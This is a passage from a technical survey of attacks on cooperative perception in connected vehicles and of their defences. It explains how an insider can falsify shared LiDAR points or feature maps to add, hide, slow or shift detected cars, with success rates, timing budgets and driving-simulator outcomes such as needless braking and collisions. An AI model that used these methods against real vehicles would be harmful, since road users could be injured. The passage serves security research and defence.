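Here $V_i$ is the ego vehicle's own sensor data, $A_i$ is the attacker's, and $X_i^{1}$ to $X_i^{N}$ are those of the honest agents. The function $f$ stands for everything an agent computes before sending, and $g$ for everything the ego vehicle computes after receiving. An attack changes one input:

$$y_i' = g\big(f(V_i),\ f(A_i)+\delta_i,\ f(X_i^{1}),\ \dots,\ f(X_i^{N})\big)$$

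The attacker looks for the change $\delta_i$ that maximises a score $I(y_i')$ within constraints $C(\delta_i)$. The score measures the attack's success, for example the detection confidence for a false car at a chosen place. The constraints keep the message plausible, for example by limiting how much each number can change. The plus sign is used loosely, since an attacker can also delete points or boxes.

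In late fusion, $f$ is the complete detector and $g$ only merges the lists of boxes. The attacker can add a car by adding a box to its own list. Hiding a car is much harder, because leaving a box out of one list does not remove it from the others. In early fusion, $f$ does almost nothing and $g$ contains the whole detector, so the attacker needs points that the detector will turn into the intended boxes. The attacker can't delete honest agents' points, but can surround them with false ones. In intermediate fusion, a neural network merges the feature maps, and a change to one map can spoil the result even where all the other maps are correct.

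### The first attack on feature maps

Small, calculated changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to the feature maps that vehicles exchange. The attacker runs a copy of the ego vehicle's network, calculates how each number in the message affects the output, and moves each number slightly in the most harmful direction. No number could change by more than 0.1, and random noise within the same limit did not affect detection.

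They tested the attack on V2VNet, an intermediate-fusion system, using scenes reconstructed from real LiDAR recordings. The table gives AP in percent at IoU 0.7. One of the agents is always the attacker. The right-hand columns show a variant of V2VNet that merges messages by taking their median instead of their mean.

| Agents | Mean, no attack | Mean, attack | Median, no attack | Median, attack |
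|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.2 | 7.6 | 82.1 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 89.9 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 67.7 |
| 6 | 92.9 | 76.2 | 90.8 | 86.3 |

Honest agents dilute the attacker's message. If a network averages $N$ feature maps, a change of $\delta$ in one of them shifts the average by $\delta/N$, which is half of $\delta$ with two agents and a sixth with six. Taking the median instead further limits the influence of a single extreme value, but with four or six agents it lowers AP by 2 to 3 points when nobody is attacking.

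More attackers do more damage, especially if they compute their changes jointly. With two attackers among four agents, AP fell to 39.0 when they worked separately and to 28.3 when they cooperated. Tu and colleagues also trained the network on attacked messages, which almost eliminated the effect. With one attacker among four agents, AP stayed at 90.0, and training against three attackers lowered AP on clean data by only 0.4 points. However, this training protects against the kind of attack it used, and the defender may not know what the attacker will do.

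Zhang and colleagues reproduced the attack and found it unrealistic for two reasons. First, the attacker can't reliably choose what the ego vehicle sees. The attack produced an average of 56.2 false objects and 3.6 missed objects per frame, and many of the false cars were off the road or faced the wrong way, which a person or a simple check would notice. Attempts to add an object at a particular place succeeded in only 21.7% of cases, and attempts to hide one succeeded in only 14.0%. Second, the attacker needs all agents' data for the current frame to compute the change, and those data arrive too late to send a message that the ego vehicle will use for that frame.

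### Falsifying a chosen object in time

Zhang and colleagues aim to add or hide one object at a chosen place without missing the deadline. Their attacker controls one vehicle, including its sensors and software, but cannot break the encryption or take over the honest vehicles nearby. They assume the attacker also knows the full perception model, because every participant needs a copy.

A LiDAR completes a sweep about every 100 ms, so the attacker has roughly that long and works one frame ahead. During frame $i-1$, the attacker computes a change that would work on the data just received. They then predict where the target will be in frame $i$, only about 100 ms later, and move the change there. They add it to the new message as soon as their own LiDAR finishes its sweep, so the message leaves without a noticeable delay.

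For early fusion, the false points must look like the output of a real scanner, with one point per laser ray and a shadow behind each object. To fake a car, Zhang and colleagues therefore place a computer model of one at the chosen position, calculate where the attacker's rays would hit it, and replace the original points along those rays. The attacker needs no knowledge of the detector to do this. To hide a car, the attacker covers it with points from an unusual shape, optimised in advance to lower the detector's confidence. The attacker must run the detector many times to optimise the shape, but doesn't need to know its internal workings. Replacing the car's points with points on the ground hid it in only 5% of cases, because the honest agents' points were still there.

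The attack works better if some rays pass through the front of the false car and land on its far side, which a real laser could not do. CARLO, an existing check for such violations, detected 77.7% of these attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 3.9%. When the attacker allowed no rays through, CARLO did barely better than chance, and the attack still succeeded in more than 70% of cases. So checking the geometry of shared points helps against careless attackers but not against those who simulate the scanner properly.

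Attacking intermediate fusion requires another method, because feature maps from honest vehicles largely cancel out the effect of false points. The attacker starts from the feature map that a dense cluster of false points would produce, improves it with one gradient step per frame, and carries the result over to the next frame. The changes stay within a 5 by 5 m square around the target, and every value stays within its normal range. Limiting the attack to one step per frame cut its success rate at adding objects by 63 percentage points, and starting from the false points' feature map recovered 53 of them.

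The point-cloud attack took less than 60 ms per frame and the feature-map attack 89 ms, including 67 ms for the gradient step. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the gradient step must finish within $T-2t$, where $T$ is the LiDAR cycle and $t$ is the time to transmit a feature map. With a 100 ms cycle, $t$ can therefore be at most 16.5 ms. A compressed map of 0.2 MB, the size in the *V2V4Real* comparison, takes 8 ms to transmit at 802.11bd's peak of 200 Mbit/s but 59 ms at 802.11p's top speed. With 802.11p, the attacker would have to plan further ahead, although intermediate fusion itself would hardly be practical.

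### How often the attacks succeeded

The simulated tests used scenes from *OPV2V* with three to five connected vehicles, one of which was the attacker. Zhang and colleagues report 211 traffic scenarios but test 300 cases of adding an object and 300 of hiding one, presumably because some scenarios supply several cases. Each case lasts ten frames, and the target is within 30 m of the ego vehicle.

| Attack | False object appears | Average IoU with intended box | Average confidence | Real object disappears |
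|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion, false or missing box | 98.7% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.3% |
| Early fusion, false points | 86.0% | 0.55 | 0.38 | 87.3% |
| Intermediate fusion, targeted | 90.0% | 0.46 | 0.71 | 99.3% |
| Intermediate fusion, Tu and colleagues | 21.7% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 14.0% |

The IoU and confidence columns refer to the false object. Any overlap with the intended box counts as success, which is a lenient criterion. In intermediate fusion, the average IoU of 0.46 is below the 0.5 that benchmarks usually require for a correct detection. In early fusion, the average confidence is only 0.38, so driving software that ignores uncertain boxes might not react to many of these false cars. However, a false car can make the ego vehicle brake without being in exactly the right place. The criterion for hiding an object is also strict, since no box may overlap the object.

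The biggest difference is in hiding objects, which almost never worked in late fusion and almost always worked in intermediate fusion. Intermediate fusion was also the most accurate method in *V2V4Real* when there was no attack. The results were similar with other detectors and other ways of merging feature maps, except in FPV-RCNN, where a second stage merges boxes from different vehicles and hiding objects was hard. This suggests that keeping each vehicle's detections separate for longer protects real objects, although it does nothing against false ones. The late-fusion result depends on an honest agent seeing the object, so it would not hold for the oncoming car at the T-junction if the attacker controlled the roadside sensor.

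Distance affected early fusion most. When the attacker was within 10 m of the target and every honest vehicle was farther away, the attack added a false object in 97.0% of cases and hid a real one in 98.3%. When these distances were reversed, the figures fell to 70.2% and 66.7%. A nearby attacker can use more rays, and a nearby honest vehicle contributes more real points. In intermediate fusion, the same reversal reduced the success rate for adding objects from 97.0% to 79.8%, but hiding still worked in 97.9% of cases.

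Zhang and colleagues did not report success separately for three, four and five vehicles, so the best evidence on the effect of the number of honest agents still comes from Tu and colleagues. A targeted attack may be less sensitive to dilution, because it can make much larger changes and concentrates them in one place. A second attacker raised success by only about 5 percentage points in early fusion and 2 in intermediate fusion, where a single attacker already succeeded in most cases. Losing 10% of all messages lowered success by 10 to 20 points, and ordinary errors in position and timing had little effect. Zhang and colleagues also tried the attacks on recordings from three real cars.

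### Imitating an honest agent

A targeted attack can still contradict what other vehicles see. Zhang and colleagues' own defence, which compares maps of free and occupied space, flagged more than 80% of their attacks. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Pretend Benign*, drop the assumption that a harmful message must contradict the ego vehicle. An honest agent confirms some of what the ego vehicle already detects, corrects some of its mistakes and adds objects that the ego vehicle can't see. Pretend Benign imitates this pattern. It barely changes objects that the ego vehicle detects confidently, so the attacker and the ego vehicle appear to agree. Where the ego vehicle is unsure, the attack hides objects that are probably real and strengthens detections that are probably wrong. It also hides real objects in the ego vehicle's blind spots and adds fake ones there.

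In *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three datasets, using two defences that compare other agents' data with the ego vehicle's view. ROBOSAC looks for a group of agents whose combined result agrees with what the ego vehicle detects alone, and FLD makes a similar comparison using feature maps.

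On *OPV2V*, AP at IoU 0.5 was 0.91 without an attack. A standard gradient attack reduced it to 0.31, but both defences flagged every instance, which brought AP back to at least 0.88. The attack by Tu and colleagues did no better against them. Pretend Benign reduced AP to 0.53, and neither defence flagged a single instance. It therefore does less damage than the standard attack to an undefended system, but far more to a defended one. On the real recordings of *V2V4Real*, Pretend Benign reduced AP from 0.53 to 0.32. ROBOSAC missed 98.5% of the attacks, and FLD missed 85.7%.

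A perfect defence, discarding only the attacker's messages, would have achieved an AP of 0.89 on *OPV2V*. Honest data from this one agent would have added only 0.02, so discarding a suspicious agent seems to reduce AP only slightly. In *V2V4Real*, which has only two cars, the ego vehicle even did slightly better alone (0.55) than with honest sharing (0.53). But AP averages over all objects, so it may understate the value of sharing when only one agent can see a particular car.

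Pretend Benign also needs full knowledge of the ego vehicle's model, and it took 5.1 s to compute a message on *OPV2V*, about 50 times as long as a LiDAR cycle. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes a faster attack that also exploits gaps in what vehicles can see. The attack uses the vehicles' overlapping views to predict where a false object is least likely to be noticed, and sets its place, timing and duration accordingly. It reduced the success rates of existing defences by up to 62% and ran at 29.9 frames per second, fast enough for a LiDAR that makes ten sweeps a second.

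### Systems that send only part of the map

These attacks mostly target systems that exchange complete feature maps. Where2comm instead saves bandwidth by sending only the parts of the map that seem most useful. Each agent estimates how likely each location is to contain an object, and the receiver can request data for places where it is unsure. The sender transmits features for the locations that seem most likely to contain an object and are most needed by the receiver, whose network gives more weight to high-confidence data.

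*GLST* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this selection helps an attacker. The system is designed to send high-confidence data about the ego vehicle's blind spot first and weight it heavily, so a high-confidence false car there gets the same priority and weight. Sending less data also leaves the receiver with less to compare. In the paper's threat model, the attacker knows the whole system but cannot read the other honest agents' feature maps, whereas earlier attacks often assumed that the attacker could.

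Pretend Benign significantly reduced Where2comm's detection accuracy on *OPV2V*. Attackers who use the same method can produce similar feature maps even without coordinating, so a defence that relies on agreement between agents may accept the attackers' data. With four attackers, defences that used a single measure of agreement did badly, while GLST, which combines three such measures, kept an AP of 0.69 at IoU 0.3.

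### Making perception too slow

An attacker may aim only to delay the ego vehicle's detections, whatever they are. *CP-FREEZER* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this by attacking non-maximum suppression, the step that deletes overlapping boxes. Most of the ego vehicle's processing takes about the same time whatever the message contains, but this step compares boxes in pairs, so the work grows roughly with the square of their number. The attack alters the feature map so that the network proposes as many boxes as possible, with enough confidence to pass the first filter and little enough overlap to avoid deletion.

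With AttFusion, a common way of merging feature maps, the average number of boxes rose from 44 to 1,236, which raised the number of possible pairs from about 950 to 763,000. The average rose from 47 to 1,603 with CoAlign, from 21 to 340 with V2VAM and from 19 to 506 with Where2comm. On the computer from the researchers' test vehicle, processing took more than 90 times as long, over 3 s per frame. A car at 50 km/h travels about 42 m in 3 s. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it caused a delay of more than 1.5 s, and every attack on this computer succeeded.

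The attacker knows the model but does not need the ego vehicle's current data, because they can shift its previous feature map to account for its movement. Defences that examine the finished list of objects do not help, because the list arrives too late. A receiver could limit the number of boxes or abandon a frame that takes too long, and either would probably prevent the extreme delays. But a limit might also discard real objects, and abandoning the frame would leave the ego vehicle with only its own sensors, much as if the attacker had jammed the radio.

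### Attacking an unknown model

The main objection to this research is that it usually assumes the attacker has a complete copy of the ego vehicle's model. Zhang and colleagues answer that participants need the model to take part, which is convincing for a fleet of identical vehicles but less so for cars from competing manufacturers. An agent needs to produce feature maps that others can use, but it doesn't necessarily need to know how they turn those maps into boxes. The objection does not apply to adding false boxes in late fusion or false points in early fusion, since neither attack requires the model.

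An attacker without the model can train a substitute and compute an attack on it, which may then transfer to the real model. Tu and colleagues found in 2021 that this barely worked. With two agents, the transferred attack reduced AP from 82.2 to 81.3, while an attack computed on the actual model reduced it to 7.6. The substitute had the same design and training data, but two networks trained separately can represent the same scene with very different numbers. When the attacker intercepted feature maps and trained the substitute to produce similar ones, AP fell to 72.5.

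The version of Pretend Benign that Lin and colleagues published in 2026 transfers much better. It needs no access to the ego vehicle's model or feedback from it. The attacker develops the attack on five substitute systems, keeps the changes that work across them, and stores these as a library of patterns. During the attack, a small network chooses where to apply the patterns. This takes 40 to 56 ms, so the attack also fits within a LiDAR cycle.

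On OPV2V, it reduced AP at IoU 0.5 from 0.91 to 0.61, while the original attack reduced it to 0.53. On V2V4Real, AP fell from 0.53 to 0.35. The results were weaker on V2XSet, a simulated dataset with roadside sensors, where AP fell from 0.86 to 0.76 and FLD missed 82.1% of the attacks. Lin and colleagues also repeated the OPV2V test on five other target systems. Across all six systems, AP fell by 0.13 to 0.41, compared with 0.28 to 0.82 when the attacker had the model.

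The targets were only partly unfamiliar to the attacker. The six systems combine two detectors with three fusion methods, and the attacker trained on every combination except the target. The substitutes therefore always included the target's detector and its fusion method, but in separate systems. A manufacturer's own system could differ in both. The attacker must also receive the ego vehicle's feature maps and send feature maps in a compatible format, which an insider can normally do as a participant.

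Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Per-Frame Search to Practical Attacks*, test the harder case of vehicles with different sensors and feature extractors. Such systems translate each sender's feature map into a form the receiver can use. Their attack, HetPoison, trains a network in advance to produce harmful changes, then runs it once per frame in about 2 ms. The table gives AP at IoU 0.5 on a version of *OPV2V* with mixed sensors. Each row after the first is for the system the attacker trained on, and each column is for the system under attack.

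| Attacker trained on | HEAL | STAMP | CodeFilling | UniTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.866 | 0.899 | 0.876 | 0.882 |
| HEAL | 0.200 | 0.072 | 0.855 | 0.564 |
| STAMP | 0.204 | 0.063 | 0.847 | 0.656 |
| CodeFilling | 0.159 | 0.109 | 0.709 | 0.800 |
| UniTrans | 0.155 | 0.126 | 0.863 | 0.128 |

Lacking the right model weakened attacks on HEAL and STAMP only slightly, weakened those on UniTrans more, and almost completely stopped the attack on CodeFilling. CodeFilling's agents choose entries from a shared codebook instead of sending arbitrary numbers, so many small changes to a feature map disappear or turn into something else. Even an attacker who trained on CodeFilling itself did limited damage. This protection doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much, since CodeFilling's AP without an attack is similar to that of the other systems.

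HetPoison can change each number in a feature map by as much as the ego vehicle's own value at the same place. Random noise of that size alone reduced HEAL's AP to 0.744. Because the changes are so large, Wang and colleagues trained the attack to keep its feature maps similar to genuine ones. LUCIA, a defence presented in *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025), gives less weight to agents whose features are unlike the others'. Against LUCIA, the attack on STAMP removed 32.5% of objects with the similarity training and 2.0% without it.

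In HEAL and STAMP, one false message also made the merged result miss 39% to 51% of the objects that only the ego vehicle's LiDAR could see. A vehicle that uses intermediate fusion for all its driving decisions could therefore be less safe under attack than one that shares nothing, unless it also runs a separate detector on its own data.

On V2X-Real, a dataset recorded from two real vehicles and two roadside units, HetPoison reduced average precision (AP) from 0.744 to 0.290 for HEAL and from 0.720 to 0.340 for STAMP when all agents used LiDAR. In these tests, the attacker trained on the same type of system as the target. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) provides some evidence that a subtler attack, which shifts objects instead of removing them, also works when attacker and victim use different feature extractors.

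## Small position errors that build up into wrong driving decisions

A wrong box can make a vehicle brake only after three more steps. The tracker has to accept the box, the predictor uses the track to estimate where the object will be over the next few seconds, and the planner chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions. Each step can shrink or enlarge the error. Tests that count wrong boxes frame by frame leave out these steps, so they can overstate or understate the danger of an attack.

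### Why single frames mislead

Trackers ignore brief errors by design. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes typical settings for a camera that records 30 frames per second. The tracker starts a track after detecting an object in 6 frames and deletes it after 60 frames without a match. To make a tracked object disappear, an attacker therefore has to fool the detector for 60 frames in a row. If each attempt had a 98% chance of success, independent of the others, this would work only about 30% of the time.

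Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed stop signs with patterns meant to hide them from detectors, filmed the approach to each sign, and measured how often the detectors missed it at each distance. They then applied those miss rates to a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The most effective pattern hid the sign in 71% of frames, yet the car never crossed the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph. The patterns worked best far from the sign, where missing it does no harm. The car needed about 15 m to stop from 30 mph, and in one test the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 m away. Designing the patterns for the whole driving system raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points.

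Commercial systems can differ even more from the detector alone. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), they commonly remember a detected sign until the car has passed it, so one correct detection can defeat an attack that hides the sign the rest of the time.

Jia and colleagues found that slightly shifting an object's bounding box does far more damage than hiding the object. The tracker still matches the shifted box to the existing track, but gives the track a false velocity. When the correct box returns, it may be too far from the predicted position to match. The false track then continues for up to 2 s, while the tracker needs 6 frames to start a new track for the real object. On 20 clips of recorded driving, shifting the box in three frames succeeded nearly every time, whereas hiding the object for three frames worked in at most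 25% of cases.

In a "move-in" attack, small position errors build up until a car beside the road or in the next lane appears to enter the ego vehicle's path, and the ego vehicle brakes unnecessarily. In a "move-out" attack, the errors make a car that is in the way appear to leave, and the ego vehicle brakes too late or not at all.

An error in a vehicle's estimate of its own position can also lead it to mispredict another car's movement. In their survey of sensor attacks, Zhang and colleagues shifted this estimate by less than 1 m on recorded data. In one example, the system then wrongly predicted that another car would accelerate towards the vehicle. They note that earlier work found prediction errors much harder to sustain over six frames than to cause in one.

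### Moving a real car by half a metre

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* applies the idea to collaborative perception. Its attack, PosePert, changes the reported position of a real car near the ego vehicle, keeping it within 0.5 m of the true position in each of three frames. The attacker is an insider who knows the perception model but cannot read the other agents' feature maps for the current frame.

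PosePert targets intermediate fusion, where honest agents' feature maps still show the car in its real place. Hiding the car and adding a new one nearby does not work well because the two positions overlap and the changes interfere. PosePert therefore computes the features that a car at the false position would produce, amplifies them to outweigh the honest ones, and corrects the result with a small neural network. This takes 36 ms, well within a LiDAR cycle.

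The first tests used single frames, with random shifts of 0.5 to 2 m and small rotations. An attack counted as successful if the detected box had an IoU above 0.5 with the intended one. Over 300 cases from OPV2V, the success rate was 75% for AttFusion, 93% for CoBEVT and 94% for V2VNet. Over 200 cases from V2X-Real, it was 76% for AttFusion.

These rates include some successes that required no attack. For a car 1.8 m wide and an intended sideways shift of 0.5 m, the correct box already has an IoU of 0.57 with the intended one. A standard gradient attack hardly moved the boxes on *OPV2V* but still succeeded 9 to 15% of the time, which roughly indicates how many successes are automatic. Even so, PosePert clearly moves boxes, and with moderate precision. Its success rate on *OPV2V* was 34 to 57% at an IoU threshold of 0.7.

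### How the error grows

A Kalman filter that receives only positions has to infer velocity from the difference between the predicted and the reported position. With the symbols used earlier, the update is

$$\hat{v} = v_{\text{pred}} + K_v\,(z - x_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K_v = \frac{C}{P+R}$$

where $C$ is the covariance between the filter's position and velocity errors. Take $P$ = 1.0 m² and $R$ = 0.5 m² as before, and suppose that $C$ is 1.5 m²/s and that none of these values changes between frames. Then $K_v$ is 1 per second. If a car is driving straight ahead and an attacker reports it 0.5 m to the side in three frames, 0.1 s apart, the filter ends with a position error of 0.5 m and a false sideways speed of 0.6 m/s. After 2 s at that speed, the car would be 1.7 m to the side, about half a lane. The shift is also far below the 3.7 m limit at which the tracker in the earlier example would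 reject the box.

A learned predictor can enlarge the error further, presumably because a real lane change also begins with a slight sideways movement. In the PosePert experiments, shifts of 0.5 m per frame produced about 1.4 m of cumulative tracking error, which is probably the sum over the three frames, since three such shifts add up to 1.5 m. The predicted path was then wrong by 3 to 5 m on average over the next 2 s, enough to put it in another lane.

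Honest agents make position errors of this size too. *CoAnchor* (2026) uses position noise of 0.6 m and a delay of 200 ms as a difficult test for collaborative perception without an attacker, and *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) found that sharing may shift boxes slightly near the ego vehicle. Random errors point in different directions, so the tracker averages much of them out, and a constant offset adds no lasting velocity. PosePert's shifts, however, all contribute to one false movement. They are hard to tell from ordinary errors in any one frame, and existing defences caught at most about 13% of them in these driving scenarios. PoseGuard, a defence proposed in the same paper, did better.

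### How often a false lane change looked dangerous

The researchers measured the effect on prediction by replaying 102 cases from *OPV2V* and 45 from V2X-Real, using only move-in attacks. They counted a case as dangerous if the predicted distance between the target car and the ego vehicle fell below 3 m, which they expect to trigger emergency braking. The table gives the share of dangerous cases by what the attacker knew about the predictor. An attacker with full knowledge can calculate how each shift affects the prediction, while one with query access can only try shifts and see what the predictor returns. In the last column, the attacker prepared the attack on GRIP++, but the ego vehicle used a different predictor, Trajectron++.

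| Fusion model and dataset | Full knowledge | Query access | Different predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, *OPV2V* | 24.5% | 18.8% | 50.0% |
| V2VNet, *OPV2V* | 46.1% | 28.4% | 38.2% |
| CoBEVT, *OPV2V* | 38.2% | 23.5% | 45.9% |
| AttFusion, V2X-Real | 11.1% | 6.7% | 9.1% |

The attack carried over to Trajectron++ because it works mainly by corrupting the track. Both predictors start from the same false positions, so the attacker doesn't need to exploit a weakness specific to either. Noise in the input affects Trajectron++'s predictions more than GRIP++'s. On *OPV2V*, Trajectron++ was also less accurate without an attack, with an average error of 1.9 to 2.3 m, depending on the fusion model, against 0.7 m for GRIP++. The two higher figures in the last column therefore don't show that an attacker does better by not knowing the predictor.

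In most cases, the attack failed to create a dangerous prediction. On *OPV2V*, the predicted distance was around 4.6 m without an attack, and the median under attack was still 3.7 to 4.4 m. With AttFusion and full knowledge of the predictor, the distance shrank in only 45% of cases. A large prediction error can be harmless. In one failed attack, the predicted path was wrong by 6.6 m on average, but it curved away from the ego vehicle.

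The 3 m threshold is also fairly easy to cross. Cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have centres about 3.5 m apart, so if the threshold refers to the distance between centres, a sideways error of about 0.5 m would be enough. Whether a planner would brake hard at that distance depends on its safety margins.

The low rates on V2X-Real correspond to only three to five dangerous cases for each type of attacker. The cars there were also farther apart, with a normal predicted distance of about 7 m. The difference from OPV2V may therefore be due more to the traffic than to the real sensor data.

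All these rates apply to situations that suit the attack. The researchers targeted the closest visible car, required it to be within 8 m shortly after the attack, and excluded slow-moving cars. On *OPV2V*, 102 of 120 candidates passed the distance filter, and the researchers conclude that vulnerable situations are not rare. But the 102 cases come from only 13 driving scenarios, so many resemble one another, and the rates do not show how often a car in ordinary traffic would be at risk.

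### When the ego vehicle reacts

The evaluation also included closed-loop tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, because a car in recorded data cannot brake in response to an attack. The ego vehicle used AttFusion and GRIP++, along with a tracker and adaptive cruise control, and shared sensing data only with the attacker.

In the move-in tests, a car in the next lane appeared to enter the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle braked needlessly in 9 of 12 runs, losing 11.7 km/h on average, about half its speed, within a second. This braking is firm but short of an emergency stop, though a driver close behind might not react in time. In the worst case, the ego vehicle slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h on a clear road.

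The move-out tests used a stopped car that stuck out slightly into the ego vehicle's lane. In 4 of 10 runs, the attack delayed braking dangerously. The time to collision (the time until impact if nothing changes) fell from 2.6 s to less than 1.5 s. In the worst case, it was 0.1 s with the ego vehicle still travelling at 22 km/h. The paper also describes collisions at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h. This attack depends less on prediction than the move-in attack does. If a stopped car blocks only the edge of the lane, shifting its perceived position by half a metre can be enough to make the lane look clear.

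In the failed runs, other parts of the system stopped the attack. In one, the false lane change was too far ahead for the planner to treat the car as an obstacle. In another, the stopped car reappeared in the lane during a frame that the attacker had not altered. On some roads where the attacker's search had found a successful attack, repeating the run did not produce braking again.

These tests show that a shift of half a metre can change what a simulated car does, but there were too few runs to estimate well how often it would. Even if the runs were a random sample, 9 successes in 12 would be consistent with a true rate from about 43% to 95%, and 4 in 10 with a rate from 12% to 74%. The speeds were also low, and no third vehicle contributed honest data. The lack of a third vehicle may matter less than the small number of runs, because one to three honest vehicles weakened the attack only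 slightly in the single-frame tests.

The PosePert tests connect published research models, and a commercial driving system could respond differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, Baidu's Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its motion. It uses the kind of neural predictor that earlier attacks exploited, but only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Elsewhere, it relies mainly on the lanes, which would probably make a false lane change harder to produce. The results also apply only to modular systems with a separate tracker, predictor and planner. A single network that turns sensor data directly into driving decisions might be more or less sensitive to the same shifts.

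### Keeping shared data away from the brakes

PosePert targets cars close to the ego vehicle, which its own sensors can usually detect, so the separation proposed for MAST is an obvious safeguard. Hallyburton and colleagues base obstacle avoidance, lane centring, adaptive cruise control and localisation only on the vehicle's own sensors, and they call the resulting picture of the road the safety-critical estimate. A second, mission-critical estimate adds the pooled data and is used for route choice, path planning and manoeuvring in cities. The researchers expect errors in this estimate to cause delays, poor routes or erratic driving.

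This separation would probably have prevented the needless braking in the move-in tests, because the cruise control would have used the neighbouring car's real position. It should also help in the move-out tests, as long as the ego vehicle's own detector finds the stopped car. A false lane change could still reach the path planner and make it choose a worse path or a lower speed. The safety-critical estimate also depends on the vehicle's own sensors, so it does not protect against an attacker who spoofs them with a laser.

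The *V2V4Real* results within 30 m suggest that giving up shared data may barely affect how well a vehicle detects nearby objects. The loss matters more at places like the T-junction, where the vehicle's own sensors detect an oncoming car only when it is very close.

*CooperDrive* (Qu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested object sharing with two real Toyota minivans at intersections with blocked views. One vehicle sent the positions of the objects it detected to the other, whose planner could use them for braking. Sharing raised the shortest time to collision from 2.05 to 6.62 s. The percentage of planning steps in which the vehicle entered a conflict zone or came too close to another road user fell from 18% to 2%. A vehicle that never brakes for shared objects would lose much of this benefit unless its path planner slowed it down early enough.

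CooperDrive gives more weight to the vehicle's own sensors when an object is in its field of view. For objects outside that view, the vehicle relies on the other vehicle's data, weighted for delay, confidence and trust in the sender. This weighting should weaken an attack on a visible neighbour, although the shared position still has some influence.

*CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) separates the vehicle's own sensor data from shared data in another way. Its planner uses only the vehicle's own sensors to propose a set of possible paths and speeds. A separate predictor also uses data from roadside units and other vehicles. If the predicted risk of the planner's choice is too high, the system switches to the closest safe alternative, usually the same path at a lower speed. Shared data can therefore trigger braking without entering the planner.

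In simulation, Li and colleagues found 303 episodes in which objects reported only by a roadside unit made the planner's choice too risky. In 73% of them, the vehicle's own sensors confirmed the conflict within 6 s, with a median delay of 1.4 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 19 m. In a harder test, they removed every pedestrian from the vehicle's own sensor data. The vehicle then collided in 51 of 72 scenarios without the roadside detections and in 19 with them.

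Li and colleagues staged those 72 scenarios by hand, and *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026) criticises such tests for covering too few of the hazards found in real traffic. The figures show what shared sensing can do when a pedestrian is hidden, but they don't measure how many collisions it would prevent in a year of driving.

CoSel also limits the effect of a false position for a visible car, because when a shared detection matches one from the vehicle's own sensors, the system keeps the prediction based on its own detection. A false report can therefore do little to hide a visible hazard. A false object in a blind spot can still make the vehicle brake, because the safety rule treats every source alike. At the T-junction, a car with this system would wait for a hidden oncoming car whether it was real or invented by an insider.

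## MAST: a simulated testbed for attacks on many agents

The PosePert driving tests involved one attacker and one ego vehicle, with no honest agent to contradict the attacker. An intersection with roadside sensors would have several agents, and an attacker might control only one or two of them. MAST, the Multi-Agent Security Testbed, simulates this situation. Hallyburton and colleagues varied the number of attacked roadside sensors and whether the attackers acted independently or followed a common plan. They counted the false objects in the list the fusion centre sends back to the ego vehicle, and the real objects missing from it.

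### Recorded scenes and exchangeable parts

MAST replays recordings from CARLA, the simulator also used in the PosePert tests. The recordings, described in *Datasets, Models, and Algorithms for Multi-Sensor, Multi-Agent Autonomy Using AVstack* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2023), contain one ego vehicle and five roadside stations that each have a camera, a LiDAR and a radar. MAST's case studies use four stations. Each station's LiDAR covers a 90-degree sector, while the ego vehicle's covers the full circle.

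To count missed objects fairly, the testbed needs to know which objects a sensor could have seen. CARLA gives the position of every car but does not report whether a building hides it. Hallyburton and Pajic work this out with a simulated depth camera, which records the distance to the nearest surface at every pixel. They project each car's box into the depth image and calculate

$$r = \frac{\text{number of pixels in the box with } |d - d_{\text{car}}| \le \tau}{\text{number of pixels in the box}}$$

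where $d$ is the recorded depth, $d_{\text{car}}$ is the true distance to the near side of the car, and $\tau$ is a tolerance, for example 5 m. A car with $r$ of at least 0.75 counts as unobstructed, and lower values mean that it is partly, mostly or completely hidden. A tolerance of 5 m is generous. If a wall stands 4 m in front of a car, the wall's pixels fall within the tolerance, and the car counts as visible. The score could then include a missed object that no sensor had a chance of detecting. This should happen about equally often with and without an attack, so it matters little when comparing the two.

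The detectors, trackers and scoring tools come from AVstack, a software library that Hallyburton, Zhang and Pajic (2022) designed to run the same algorithm on many datasets and simulators. Such tests were rare. Among the top 50 entries on the leaderboard of KITTI, a popular driving dataset, Hallyburton et al. found 18 with a journal or conference publication, and only one of the 18 had also run on both of the larger datasets they checked. One obstacle is that data sources define their coordinates differently. CARLA uses a left-handed system, so careless conversion swaps left and right. In a security test, a car on the wrong side of the road would look like one false object and one missed object, as if an attacker had moved it. AVstack attaches a coordinate frame to every position and converts between frames automatically.

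AVstack is written in Python, which normally runs only one thread at a time, so before MAST it was useful mainly for analysing data after it had been collected. Hallyburton and colleagues connected it to ROS2, the second version of the Robot Operating System. ROS2 runs each part of a robot's software as a separate process, called a node, and nodes exchange messages over named channels, called topics. In MAST, one node plays back the recording, and each agent has nodes that turn its data into tracks. At the fusion centre, a broker node collects and aligns the tracks, and a primary node clusters, merges and tracks them. A short configuration file names the algorithm for each step, so a researcher can replace a tracker without rewriting the other steps.

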